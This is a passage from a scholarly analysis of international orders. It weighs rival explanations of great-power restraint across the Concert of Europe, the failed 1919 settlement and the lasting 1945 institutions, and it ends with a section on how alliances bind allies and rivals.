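The political scientist Korina Kagan is more sceptical about cooperation itself. She studied the powers' behaviour over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and found a great deal of ordinary power politics. The political scientist Dan Lindley quotes her conclusion that the Concert's admirers had lost their strongest example of an institution that provides security. Lindley takes a middle position. In Slantchev's summary, the meetings clarified the powers' intentions, which made it easier for governments to threaten one another without starting a war by mistake.

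### What would tell them apart

All four explanations are compatible with many years of peace, so it is more useful to look at cases in which a strong state could have made a gain at little immediate risk. If shared rules restrained it, its officials should have treated the gain as wrong or unlawful. If institutions restrained it, they should have worried about breaking an agreement or losing their place in the alliance. If the map restrained it, they should have been content with what they had or afraid of particular opponents. If nothing restrained it, they should have taken what they could.

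Slantchev says his argument would be refuted if Britain or Russia had tried to change Europe's borders, if states, especially Russia or Austria, had returned to eighteenth-century opportunism, or if France or Prussia had changed the map without opposition. He can look for such events in only one system. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, points to another problem with reasoning from this one case. The political scientist Robert Jervis based his definition of a concert on the Concert of Europe, and holds that concerts arise only after a great war against a state seeking to dominate the system. That appears to rule out building one today to prevent such a war.

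The private papers of Russian officials are the best evidence available, because Russia had the largest army and the most tempting neighbour. In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, Rendall (2006) uses them to examine several crises and test the claim, which he attributes to the political scientist John Mearsheimer, that great powers will run large risks to dominate their region. The papers also help to distinguish between the explanations of the Concert.

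The earliest crisis came in the winter of 1814–15, during the Congress of Vienna. Russia wanted Poland, Prussia wanted Saxony, and Britain, Austria and France signed a secret defensive alliance against them in January. Tsar Alexander told the French minister Talleyrand that he had 200,000 men in the Duchy of Warsaw and that anyone who objected could try to drive him out. He got most of what he wanted in Poland, then helped press Prussia into accepting less than half of Saxony's population. Rendall thinks Russia could have fought for mastery of Europe in the autumn of 1814 with a fair chance of winning. French officials doubted that their own army would want to fight alongside Austria, and British troops were still at war with the United States.

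Rendall admits that the internal evidence of Russian confidence is weak and that much of the rest is public boasting. If he is right, though, Alexander passed up a war he thought he could win, and he did so nearly a year before the victors signed Article VI, so the congress system cannot explain his decision. Slantchev's argument fits better, because Alexander had his Polish kingdom and little reason to fight for Prussia's claim.

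### Russia and the Greek revolt

In 1821 the Greeks rose against the Ottoman Empire, which ruled them. Ottoman reprisals against Greeks and interference with Russian shipping gave Alexander grounds for war. He sent an ultimatum, and when the Ottoman government rejected it, he began to prepare an attack.

The settlement of 1815 did not cover Ottoman territory. The Ottoman government itself proposed bringing its disputes with Russia into the talks at Vienna, then turned the idea down. According to the archival research in *A Priceless Grace?* (2022), it did so because of conflicts inside its cabinet, rivalries among the great powers, and European demands for commercial advantages in return for security. Alexander pointed out in 1821 that the treaty did not protect the Ottoman Empire. This exclusion weakens Kagan's case, because the powers' hard bargaining over Turkey does not show that they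 would have ignored the rules they made for Europe. It also makes any restraint Russia showed there more interesting, because the treaty did not require it.

Alexander did not go to war, although Austria and Britain were in no position to stop him. Schroeder thinks the worst he faced was a British declaration of neutrality. Alexander may still have feared that a war of conquest would unite Europe against him. But an internal report written for his successor in early 1826 gave other reasons: he had not wanted to change his relations with the leading powers, weaken the guarantees of the general peace, or help revolutionaries, and he had hoped his allies would cooperate with him.

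This is the best evidence for a restraining institution. Alexander valued the alliance enough to give up a military victory for it, roughly as Ikenberry and Mitzen would predict. But he also hated revolutions and saw the alliance as a defence against them. That could explain his decision too, and his restraint might have ended if the alliance had stopped serving that purpose. Alexander also played a personal part in the decision, and in Ikenberry's terms, restraint that depends on the character of one autocrat is weakly bound.

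Alexander died in 1825, and the same treaties did not keep his brother Nicholas I at peace. Britain, fearing that Russia would act alone, agreed with it in April 1826 to seek self-government for Greece. In July 1827 France joined them in the Treaty of London, and the three promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or commercial advantages from the Greek settlement. They sent a fleet to enforce a ceasefire, and it ended up destroying the Turkish and Egyptian ships at Navarino. In April 1828, after the Sultan had declared a holy war against Russia, Nicholas went to war with him.

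The Treaty of London is closer to institutional binding than anything the congresses produced, because it required Russia to give up in advance the gains its neighbours feared. But it applied only to Greece, and it did not prevent the war of 1828. Kagan's reading fits that war well, since Russia fought when it had a grievance and a weak opponent.

It fits less well with the end of the war. By the summer of 1829 Russian troops were approaching Constantinople, and Britain and France had no plan to stop them. The French government proposed a partition of the Ottoman Empire. The Russian foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, told the commanding general that the matter was in his hands. Nicholas still made peace in September. Russia took a modest strip of land on its Asian border and kept occupying the provinces of Moldavia and Wallachia until 1834.

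Rendall finds the reasons in the papers of the Russian committee that discussed what to do. One official, Dmitrii Dashkov, wrote that Russia needed security and influence more than territory, and could get both more easily by preserving the Ottoman Empire. Russia now had a weak neighbour it could push around. If the empire collapsed, other powers would take shares of it, and a stronger state might replace it. Nesselrode expected no immediate resistance, but thought coalitions would eventually form against Russia and cause a general war.

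These officials were calculating Russian interests, and Article VI is not among the reasons Rendall reports. They were satisfied with Russia's borders, as Slantchev says a winner of 1815 should have been. But they feared a coalition that did not yet exist, which is a weaker deterrent than the one Slantchev describes for France and Prussia. The moderate result gives Schroeder some support, though the committee argued more from long-term disadvantages than from rights or law.

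Rendall concludes that the balance of power and the character of governments together kept the peace. The balance mattered most in restraining France, the one dissatisfied power. Russia and Prussia were easy to deter because their rulers did not much want to expand in Europe. He finds it odd that Slantchev denies that a balance of power explains the peace, since Slantchev's own account relies so heavily on fear of a blocking coalition.

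They also disagree about Prussia in 1830, when the Belgians rebelled against their Dutch king. Prussia stayed out after France warned that it would resist an intervention. Slantchev takes this as an example of how the map restrained states, since France had an obvious interest in keeping Prussian troops out of Belgium. Rendall accepts that the French threat was enough to stop Prussia but doubts that it was needed. King Frederick William III hated war, and his foreign minister wrote that it would damage the economy even if the military situation were better. A Prussian plan to attack, abandoned because of France, would be strong evidence for Slantchev, but the evidence Rendall cites shows a government looking for reasons not to intervene.

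The Belgian crisis also shows what the Concert could do. The five powers met in London, promised not to seek territory or special influence for themselves, and settled the terms of Belgian independence. When the Dutch attacked in 1831, a French army drove them out, and the other powers allowed this on condition that the army then left. France asked for a small change to the border, dropped the request when Britain objected, and withdrew. The conference let the powers distinguish what they would tolerate from what they would fight over. Britain took part without any standing obligation to attend, having given up the regular congresses nearly ten years before.

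The settlement lasted until the interests behind it changed. By the 1850s Nicholas was involved in another quarrel over the Ottoman Empire, and the Crimean War set Russia against Britain and France, which left Russia with less reason to defend the map of 1815. Prussia had meanwhile grown stronger from the Rhineland, which the other powers had given it as a burden in 1815, before anyone knew how much its coal would be worth. Slantchev doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer even without the Crimean War. The territorial settlement did not achieve lock-in, because it did not survive the rise of Prussia, which by 1871 had fought Austria and France and united Germany.

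## Why did the order of 1919 fail and that of 1945 last?

Germany went to war with France, Russia and Britain in 1914, and the United States joined the war against it in April 1917. By the armistice of November 1918, Britain and France owed the American government billions of dollars, and the American economy was far larger than any in Europe. At the Paris peace conference, President Woodrow Wilson proposed a permanent organisation of states. The other victors accepted his plan, but the United States Senate voted it down. After the Second World War the United States, under the same constitution, helped to found the United Nations, the IMF, the GATT trade agreement and NATO, all of which still exist in some form.

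Ikenberry treats both settlements as attempts at institutional binding and thinks circumstances favoured the attempt much more in 1945. His theory gives two reasons to expect this: a wider gap in power and more democratic partners.

### What Wilson offered

Wilson's League of Nations had a Council on which the main victors would sit permanently, an Assembly with one vote for each member, and a standing secretariat. Article 10 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* committed members to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. Under Article 16, if a member went to war without first trying arbitration or the Council, the others promised to cut off all trade and financial dealings with it at once, and the Council would recommend what forces each should contribute.

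This was a much larger commitment than Britain's 1815 promise to hold meetings. If Germany had attacked Belgium, an American government would have had to stop trading with Germany or break its word. Still, the Covenant left the United States several ways to limit or escape its obligations. Almost every Council decision required unanimity, so the American representative could block it. A member could leave after two years' notice. Article 21 protected the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas.

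Wilson met the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations at the White House on 19 August 1919 and stressed the ways the United States could avoid being bound by the League. According to the committee's record, *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), he told the senators that the Council could only give advice, that it could give none without an American vote, and that Congress would remain free to decide on war or peace. He said Article 10 created "a moral, not a legal, obligation". Yet he also called the article the backbone of the Covenant and said that without it the League would be hardly more than a debating society.

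Wilson had to convince the French that the United States would come to their defense while assuring senators that it would not be obliged to do so. He used the phrase "moral obligation" to satisfy both, but it made both nervous.

Wilson also practised a kind of restraint that gave up little. He told the committee he thought the United States should claim nothing under the general reparation clauses, which made Germany pay for war damage. The American share would have been very small, and he "coveted the moral advantage" of refusing it. The refusal might have won some goodwill, but it would not have limited what any later president could do.

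### The guarantee to France

France wanted a firmer guarantee of its security than the League. It had lost its main ally to the revolution in Russia, and Marshal Foch, the Allied supreme commander, thought that France would be safe only if it controlled the Rhine. The prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, officially demanded a separate German state on the river's left bank, or else a permanent occupation. On 14 March 1919 Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, offered instead that their countries would come to France's aid immediately if Germany attacked, without waiting for the League.

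Clemenceau told two colleagues that day that France could stand alone on the Rhine or return to roughly its borders of 1814 with America and Britain as allies, according to *A Mad President Breaks the Atlantic Alliance* (2025), by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He preferred the allies, but as a hedge he obtained, after long negotiations, a fifteen-year occupation of the left bank. It could be extended if the guarantees against Germany proved insufficient, for example because the Senate had refused to ratify.

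*Status of the Treaties of the Conference*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, lists the guarantee as two linked agreements, though historians often describe it as one treaty among three countries. Both agreements date from 28 June 1919, the day the victors and Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. The British agreement, whose text the Office also publishes, would come into force only when the United States had ratified the American one. Lloyd George had slipped in the word "only" just before the signing, and Clemenceau had not noticed.

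The French and British parliaments approved the guarantee, the House of Commons unanimously. Wilson sent the American agreement to the Senate only on 29 July, after Republican senators had repeatedly pressed him for it. The Senate never considered it and returned it to the State Department in 1935. Without American ratification, Britain had no obligation either. Foch later wrote that all that remained of the promises was "our abandonment". France had given up its claim to a permanent hold on the Rhine in exchange for a guarantee that never took legal effect. Losses of this kind make weaker states wary of relying on stronger allies.

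Yet this was the part of Wilson's settlement that his opponents liked best. Leading Republicans, among them Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, Elihu Root and Philander Knox, were ready to defend France against Germany, but they objected to an organisation that might draw the United States into quarrels anywhere. Castlereagh had taken a similar position a century earlier, when he promised troops against France but refused to police the rest of Europe.

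### The votes in the Senate

Lodge led the Republican majority and chaired the committee that Wilson had met. He attached fourteen reservations to the treaty. The most important, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, concerned Article 10. Under this reservation, the United States would have no obligation to protect another country's territory or independence, or to use its forces for that purpose, unless Congress provided for it in that particular case.

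Legally, this was close to what Wilson had told the committee in August, but the two men disagreed about whether to put it in the act of ratification. Wilson argued that the other governments, and even the German assembly, would then have to accept the new wording, and that each might add reservations of its own until nobody knew what the Covenant meant. He also believed that a formal disclaimer would gut Article 10. He had a point, since a promise with a written exception reassures people less than one without. But the British and French governments, which needed the reassurance, indicated that they would accept the reservations.

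Few of Wilson's opponents wanted to withdraw from the world. *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, in the history magazine *Origins*, separates the "reservationists", who would join the League on conditions, from a small group of "irreconcilables", who rejected it altogether. Counts of the irreconcilables range from about twelve to sixteen.

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected it with Lodge's reservations by 39 to 55, and then without them by 38 to 53, according to the Senate's own account. Wilson's supporters helped defeat the first version, most Republicans helped defeat the second, and the irreconcilables opposed both. Hardly anyone voted for both versions, so about three-quarters of the Senate had accepted the treaty in one form or the other.

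Five Democrats and four Republicans spent two weeks in January 1920 looking for wording that both parties could support (Lodge and Hitchcock, 1920, *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany*), but did not find it. On 15 March the Senate adopted an amended reservation on Article 10 by 56 votes to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). Wilson urged the Democrats to reject any treaty that contained it. On 19 March, 21 of them voted for the treaty with reservations anyway, and it won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

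In August 1921 the United States signed a separate peace treaty with Germany. The treaty kept the rights and advantages that Versailles had given the Americans but, as the Office of the Historian notes, did not mention the League.

Some people have blamed Wilson's refusal to compromise on the severe stroke he suffered in October 1919, but most contemporaries blamed his character, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. Lodge hated Wilson and may have offered the reservations to sink the treaty. A different president or majority leader could well have produced a different result, so it is hard to treat the outcome as a necessary effect of American power or institutions.

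The episode exposes a gap in Ikenberry's argument about democracy. He thinks the separation of powers makes American promises more credible, because no president can suddenly reverse a policy. In 1919 the same separation stopped Wilson from keeping a promise he had already signed. American openness did at least let the other governments see the danger coming. Clemenceau's extendable occupation and Lloyd George's "only" were both precautions against the Senate.

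The Senate fell seven votes short of approving the Treaty of Versailles, but that did not cause the Second World War. The League started work in January 1920 without the United States, and the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, acknowledges that the League's own flaws and a harsh peace might have ruined it anyway. The United States also remained active abroad. Its bankers helped renegotiate German reparations in 1924, and at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–2 its government accepted limits on battleships although it could have outbuilt every rival. But it did not promise to defend any country in Europe, so the Europeans had to plan for their security without that guarantee.

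### The IMF

Franklin Roosevelt, who was president from 1933 to 1945, had run for vice-president in 1920 on a ticket that supported the League. He and his successor, Harry Truman, shaped the kind of world leadership that the United States took on after 1945, which Origins describes as largely a response to Wilson's defeat. The League's economic staff moved to Princeton in 1940 and helped prepare the United Nations.

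The International Monetary Fund began as two rival drafts. John Maynard Keynes, for the British Treasury, wanted a clearing union in which countries would settle their accounts in a new international currency. A country in deficit could overdraw up to a quota based on its prewar trade. Countries in surplus would have to accept the new currency as payment and would pay a charge on large balances. Contemporaries expected the United States to be the main creditor and thought it might have to lend as much as $23 billion. Harry Dexter White, of the US Treasury, proposed a fund into which each member would pay a fixed subscription, which would limit a creditor's risk to that amount.

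White's design prevailed at the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944, but the United States conceded a good deal within it. It subscribed $2.75 billion of the Fund's $8.8 billion and undertook to give other governments gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce. It let members keep currency controls for a transitional period. It even accepted a clause, never used, that let members restrict their purchases from the United States if the Fund declared the dollar scarce.

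The United States kept a veto over changes to the rules of the International Monetary Fund. Votes depended mainly on quotas, which would have given the Americans about 28 percent if all 44 countries at the conference had joined. The Soviet Union stayed out, and the American share came to about a third. Ordinary business needed only a majority, so the other members could in principle outvote the United States. But changing quotas or amending the Fund's articles took 80 percent of the votes, which the others could not reach without the Americans. By the time the American share fell below a fifth, the members had raised the threshold to 85 percent, which preserved the veto. The rules helped the United States keep its influence as its power declined, as Ikenberry says institutions do for a leading state, though it helped that the United States could veto changes to them.

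### The Security Council

Every member of the League's Council had a veto over most decisions. The UN Charter of 1945 gave one to only five states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those they had opposed. Small countries protested against the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them to show what would happen to the Charter without it.

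Under the UN Charter, the United States accepted a general ban on the threat or use of force against other states and, like every other member, a single vote in the General Assembly. It also had to accept a Soviet veto, which Moscow used dozens of times before the Americans cast their first in 1970. The powers it kept were more important. The Security Council could take no enforcement action against the United States or its friends without American consent, and nobody could amend the Charter without it. Article 51 allowed states to defend one another until the Council acted. Congress reserved the right to approve any agreement to supply troops to the Council, and no government ever concluded one.

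So the Charter bound weak states more tightly than strong ones. This weakens the case that the United Nations was an act of American self-restraint, and it is probably a large part of why the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

### The British loan

Britain came out of the war close to bankruptcy, and Truman stopped wartime aid within days of Japan's surrender. Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift, or at least an interest-free loan. In December 1945 he came away with a credit of $3.75 billion at 2 percent, repayable over fifty years, and another $650 million to settle wartime accounts.

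The loan's interest rate was low, Britain could ask to postpone interest in bad years, and the Americans wrote off most of what Britain owed for wartime supplies. In return, Britain had to support the American proposals on trade and, within a year of the loan taking effect, let people who earned pounds in current trade change them into dollars. Bretton Woods had given Britain longer to make pounds convertible. The United States therefore used the loan to take back part of what it had conceded in the Fund, from a partner whose only other large lender was Canada, which could offer less.

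Britain made the pound convertible on 15 July 1947, but holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August after spending much of the American loan. The Americans accepted the suspension. By using their bargaining power to the full, they had damaged the country that their wider plans depended on. This episode supports the claim that a leading state can lose by pressing its advantage better than any other in these years. It also shows that the restraint of the late 1940s came partly from failure, and that American officials had not planned all of it in 1944.

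### Trade

In October 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in Geneva, agreeing to cut tariffs and to extend each cut to all the others. The Americans opened their market, the largest in the world, and tolerated many exceptions. Britain kept most of its preferences for the Empire and Commonwealth. Countries short of foreign currency could restrict imports. Groups of countries could abolish tariffs among themselves while keeping them against outsiders, as Western Europe later did.

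The United States also protected itself. It applied much of GATT only as far as existing American law allowed, could raise tariffs again if imports seriously hurt an industry, and could leave on sixty days' notice. GATT had no organisation of its own, and any country that lost a dispute, including the United States, could block the ruling.

GATT was supposed to be a stopgap until the creation of an International Trade Organization, in which each member would have one vote. More than fifty countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. Many American businesses disliked the charter because they thought it gave foreign governments too many exceptions and foreign investors too little protection. Truman sent it to Congress in 1949 and gave up on it in December 1950. Most other governments had been waiting to see what Congress would do, so the organisation was never created.

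For the second time in thirty years, the United States had failed to ratify an agreement it had signed. The failure mattered much less this time because GATT already existed, and Truman had joined it under powers that Congress had given him to negotiate tariffs. GATT was meant to be temporary, but it lasted until 1995, when the World Trade Organization absorbed it.

### Marshall aid

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants. It asked the recipients to draw up a joint programme and, in the first year, to propose how to divide the money among themselves, which gave them a real share in the decision. The Americans also let the Europeans discriminate against American exports while they were short of dollars, and helped finance a payments system among them that made this easier.

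Congress voted Marshall Plan money a year at a time and could stop it. American officials ran a mission in each country. Governments that received grants had to set aside an equal sum in their own currency, and could spend nearly all of it only with American agreement. At least half of the goods had to travel in American ships. In 1948 the IMF, where the United States had the most votes, decided that countries in the programme should normally not borrow dollars from it, so for several years Washington alone controlled the main channel of credit to Europe.

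Marshall aid was therefore mainly benefit-sharing. It resembled the free electricity in the river example more than the votes on the commission, and the United States could have stopped it after any year without breaking a promise. The aid contributed to binding indirectly. It paid European governments to work together, and the committee that divided it became a permanent organisation.

### NATO

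Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. The European governments wanted a promise of automatic help. In March 1948, Britain, France and the Low Countries had promised by treaty to give all the aid in their power to any of them that was attacked. American senators would not accept such a commitment. Under Article 5 of the 1949 treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

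Each member therefore decides for itself whether to fight. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, so the US Congress keeps a say in the decision. Lodge had asked for essentially this in 1919. The guarantee to France was stronger on paper, because it would have committed the United States to come "immediately" to France's aid.

The United States conceded its first peacetime commitment to defend Europe, and could not leave the treaty for twenty years. It kept the right to decide whether to go to war. It also kept sole control of its atomic bombs, because negotiations on international control of atomic energy, begun in 1946, had stalled. When a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the treaty would mean sending substantial numbers of American troops to Europe, he said it absolutely would not.

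After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman decided to send four more divisions to Europe and appointed General Eisenhower to command a joint force. The Senate approved the deployment in April 1951 after a long debate, but said that Truman should send no more divisions without approval from Congress. The troops did more to reassure the allies than the wording of Article 5. An attack on West Germany would now have killed Americans on the first day, and any president would have found it hard to decide that a diplomatic protest was the only action necessary.

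### Why Congress agreed

Roosevelt and Truman avoided Wilson's mistakes. They appointed senators from both parties to the delegation at San Francisco and let them change the texts. They also spread the order over many separate agreements and submitted some to Congress as ordinary laws, which need only a simple majority. Wilson had put the League into the peace treaty with Germany, so the Senate could not reject one without rejecting the other.

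| Measure | Senate vote | Share in favour | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles with reservations, November 1919 | 39–55 | 41.5% | Two-thirds |
| Versailles without reservations, November 1919 | 38–53 | 41.8% | Two-thirds |
| Versailles with reservations, March 1920 | 49–35 | 58.3% | Two-thirds |
| Bretton Woods, July 1945 | 61–16 | 79.2% | Half |
| UN Charter, July 1945 | 89–2 | 97.8% | Two-thirds |
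| British loan, May 1946 | 46–34 | 57.5% | Half |
| Marshall aid, March 1948 | 69–17 | 80.2% | Half |
| North Atlantic Treaty, July 1949 | 82–13 | 86.3% | Two-thirds |

The British loan of 1946 passed the Senate with a slightly smaller share of the vote than the Versailles treaty received when it failed in March 1920. The loan needed only a simple majority. Under that rule the treaty would have had enough votes, though Wilson might still have refused to complete the ratification. Procedure explains only part of the difference. The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty easily won two-thirds of the Senate, because by then many more senators supported what the president proposed.

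### Why the second order lasted

Part of the 1945 order did not last. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, dropping the Bretton Woods promise that cost the leading state most. Within two years the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. The IMF survived by turning to other work, and the trade rules, the Security Council and NATO carried on.

Institutional design explains some of this. Because the agreements were separate, the failure of the trade organisation did not bring down the Fund. The exceptions let governments stay inside the rules in bad years. The new bodies also won defenders among the people who worked through them. But the League also had exceptions and a secretariat, and it still declined, so good design is not enough. Ikenberry argues that the Soviet Union let a united Germany join NATO in 1990 partly because Soviet leaders saw that Western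 institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. He may be right, but the Soviet Union was also in an economic crisis, and West Germany was offering it money. Schweller, who doubts that NATO really limits American power, could accept all of this and still think that the institutions mattered little.

American democracy cannot by itself explain why the order of 1945 lasted and that of 1919 did not, because the United States was a democracy both times. Its partners changed more. West Germany, Italy and Japan became stable democracies after 1945, and Ikenberry's theory predicts that this would make the order last. But they did so during or soon after occupation by the United States and its allies, so their democracy was partly a product of American power.

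The Soviet threat is the strongest rival explanation. The American government designed the Fund and the Security Council while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and expected it to join both, so those institutions cannot have been a response to the Cold War. The most demanding American commitments all came later. Supporters of the British loan in Congress increasingly argued for it as a way to keep Britain out of Moscow's reach. Congress passed Marshall aid weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and the Senate voted on NATO just after the Soviet blockade of Berlin. American troops for NATO arrived after the attack on South Korea. Without the threat there would probably still have been a Fund and a Council, each with an American veto, but it is hard to say what would have persuaded Congress to go further. The institutions outlived the threat, which is good evidence that something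 else helped the order survive, but does not explain why the Americans committed so much to it in the first place.

The United States also had a greater advantage over its allies in 1945 than in 1919. In 1919 Britain still had the largest navy and France the strongest army in Europe, and both could pursue their own settlement. In 1945 no other country could lend on the American scale, and a government that disliked the terms had few alternatives. Ikenberry reports a similar realist argument, that the United States used its resources to win over its allies and so kept them from balancing against it. The historian Stephen Wertheim takes a darker view of American motives. Responsible Statecraft (2020) summarises his account, in which the policy came from an elite that began to seek "dominance in the name of internationalism" after the fall of France in 1940 and regarded military supremacy as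 its foundation.

Wertheim's reading fits the vetoes well. It fits less well with the exceptions in GATT, the tolerance of European discrimination against American goods, and the retreat over the pound, where the Americans gave up things they were strong enough to demand. But those concessions are not evidence for Ikenberry's motive either, which is the expectation of decline. American officials could see that a ruined Europe would buy nothing and might turn communist. They had reason to be generous without forecasting their own country's decline, and in 1947 few people would have found such a forecast pressing.

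### How far the comparison goes

The United States had a larger lead in power over other states in 1945 than in 1919, and it faced a more frightening rival, at least from 1947. The victors occupied Germany after the second war, whereas in 1919 they had left it with its own government and most of its industry. Roosevelt and Truman also handled the Senate differently from Wilson, and they asked for separate agreements instead of one. With only two cases and this many differences between them, almost any favoured explanation will fit.

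The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for identifying the cause. The strength of the written promise did not determine whether the order lasted, because the 1919 guarantee to France was firmer than Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty and never took effect. American democracy and a large economic lead were not enough, since the United States had both in 1919. The Senate did not reject every commitment to Europe in principle, as most senators would have accepted some version of the League.

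The comparison cannot separate the effect of the Soviet threat from that of American power in the years when the binding became deep, because both were at their height between 1947 and 1951. The two cases are also not independent. The people who designed the order of 1945 remembered Wilson's defeat, and they wrote the vetoes, the reservations about Congress and the right to decide for themselves into the texts before they signed them. If Wilson had won the seven votes he lacked in the Senate, Roosevelt might not have known that these protections were needed.

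## Does it matter whether the leader binds allies or rivals?

Most of the commitments the United States made after 1945 were to countries that wanted its protection. The Security Council, however, tied it to the Soviet Union, which soon became its main opponent. Binding serves different purposes in the two cases. A leading state binds allies to keep them from reckless moves and to convince them that it will not bully or desert them. It binds a rival so that the rival would lose something by breaking shared rules.

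Anderson writes in *Weapon of Power, Matrix of Management* that a strong state can use a military alliance to manage its weaker partners, and that possible enemies can use one to reach an understanding. He thinks NATO has done both, though not equally. The difference between these uses affects whom a leading state should invite into a shared body, including any joint AI project.

### Keeping friends in check

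In *Alliances, 1815–1945*, first published in 1976, Schroeder (2004) starts from the legal definition of an alliance as a promise to fight but argues that great powers also used alliances to control their partners. He calls alliances "tools of management" as well as weapons.

Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary could restrain Austria only while Germany was willing to refuse its help. In their treaty of 1879, each promised to help the other if Russia attacked. In the winter of 1887–8 some Austrian generals wanted to attack Russia first. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, told Vienna that the treaty covered only defence, and in February 1888 the two governments published the text. In July 1914 a later German government promised Austria its full support against Serbia, and the alliance helped to draw Germany into the First World War.

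Motives like Bismarck's were common. In *Warring Friends*, the political scientist Jeremy Pressman surveyed about a century of alliances in Europe and Asia and found that the wish to restrain a partner mattered as much as the wish for mutual protection. Weaker states accept restraint because they get something different from the alliance. In Turney's (2017) model, the stronger state gains more influence abroad and the weaker one gains a guarantee of its security, so she expects unequal partners to build joint institutions more often than equal ones.

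### American control in Asia

The American alliances in East Asia are the best-known example. NATO is based on a single treaty with many members, but in Asia the United States signed separate treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954. Scholars call this the "hub-and-spokes" system. The political scientist Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2009) that American officials chose it because it gave them the most control.

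Two of the allies had leaders who could have started a war and expected Americans to fight in it. Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, talked openly of marching north to reunify Korea, and Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, wanted to retake mainland China. American officials would normally have kept their distance from both men, but they believed that if one small Asian country fell to communism, its neighbours might follow. They decided to defend both countries and to make them dependent enough to control.

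In *Powerplay*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Cha and Myers describe, for example, how President Eisenhower held back a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop paying guerrillas who raided China from Burma. Cha says such pressure sometimes worked and sometimes failed. A joint organisation would have made it harder to apply, because other members would have had a say. According to FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018), Cha thinks the European model would have "diluted" American influence in Asia.

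Yasuhiro Izumikawa, in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020), disputes this. He agrees that the system suited American interests better than a joint alliance would have, because small allies could have constrained the United States more easily by acting together. But he finds that Washington kept trying to create a joint alliance until the early 1960s, well after signing the three separate treaties. Eisenhower's National Security Council often listed such an alliance among its goals. Cha dismisses an earlier proposal, from 1950–51, as "window dressing".

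Izumikawa argues that the allies wanted separate treaties because American protection was worth far more to them than anything they could offer one another. The safer each felt with the United States, the less reason it had to work with the others. Australia and New Zealand also refused to join a group with Japan, which they still feared, and Japan did not want to join one either.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Eisenhower's bargaining over aircraft is good evidence that the United States used its alliances for control. It is weaker evidence that officials rejected a joint alliance to keep that control, and Izumikawa's later documents count against that claim. Either way, the system bound each ally to Washington but not to the others. Cha thinks this is why Japan had little incentive to reconcile with its neighbours.

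Dependence also gave the weaker side some leverage. In June 1953, while the Americans were negotiating an armistice in Korea, Rhee released more than 25,000 North Korean prisoners of war to wreck the talks. Washington won his grudging acceptance of the armistice by promising him a defence treaty and aid. But South Korea left its army under American command after the ceasefire, which took away much of Rhee's ability to attack the North.

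### West Germany inside NATO

In Europe the United States used a joint institution to control an ally that had recently been an enemy. After the Korean War began, the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. France, which Germany had occupied a few years earlier, did not want a German army. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan to put German troops into a common European force, so Western governments looked for another way to rearm West Germany safely.

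The Western allies agreed in October 1954 that West Germany would join NATO, which it did in May 1955. West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and not to use force to reunify Germany. It also put its combat units under NATO command. In return, the allies ended their occupation. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the Continent, so that France would not face a rearmed Germany alone.

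These terms restrained Germany but also gave it a vote in the alliance and a guarantee of its defence. They restrained Britain too, and made it harder for the United States to leave. This was closer to what Deudney and Ikenberry call co-binding than the Asian treaties were. The arrangement lasted, but West Germany also had the Soviet army across its border and no protector outside the alliance, so its good conduct is only limited evidence that the rules themselves restrained it.

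### Who was inside, and who was outside

The postwar settlements differed in how they treated the defeated power and other possible enemies. The victors of 1815 admitted France to their meetings after three years, which McMillan (2007) would class among the Concert's practices of "restraint via intimacy". The victors of 1919 at first excluded Germany.

| Order | Inside | Outside | What followed |
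|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe, 1815 | The four victors, and France from 1818 | The Ottoman Empire | Great powers did not fight one another until the Crimean War, which began over Ottoman affairs |
| League of Nations, 1920 | Britain, France, Italy, Japan and many smaller states | Germany until 1926, the Soviet Union until 1934, the United States throughout | Japan and Germany announced their departure in 1933 and Italy in 1937 |
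| United Nations, 1945 | All the main victors, including the Soviet Union | Germany and Japan at first | Vetoes often blocked the Security Council, but no great power left |
| NATO, 1949 | The United States, Canada and much of Western Europe, with West Germany from 1955 | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union formed a rival alliance, and the two never fought |
| NATO after 1991 | A united Germany and, from 1999, former Soviet allies | Russia, which had the right to be consulted | Russia cooperated at times, then invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 |

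Membership in an institution did not by itself restrain states. Japan had a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council when its army seized Manchuria in 1931. Exclusion did not always lead to war either. The Soviet Union and NATO faced each other for forty years without fighting a war, although fear of nuclear war probably explains that better than institutional membership does.

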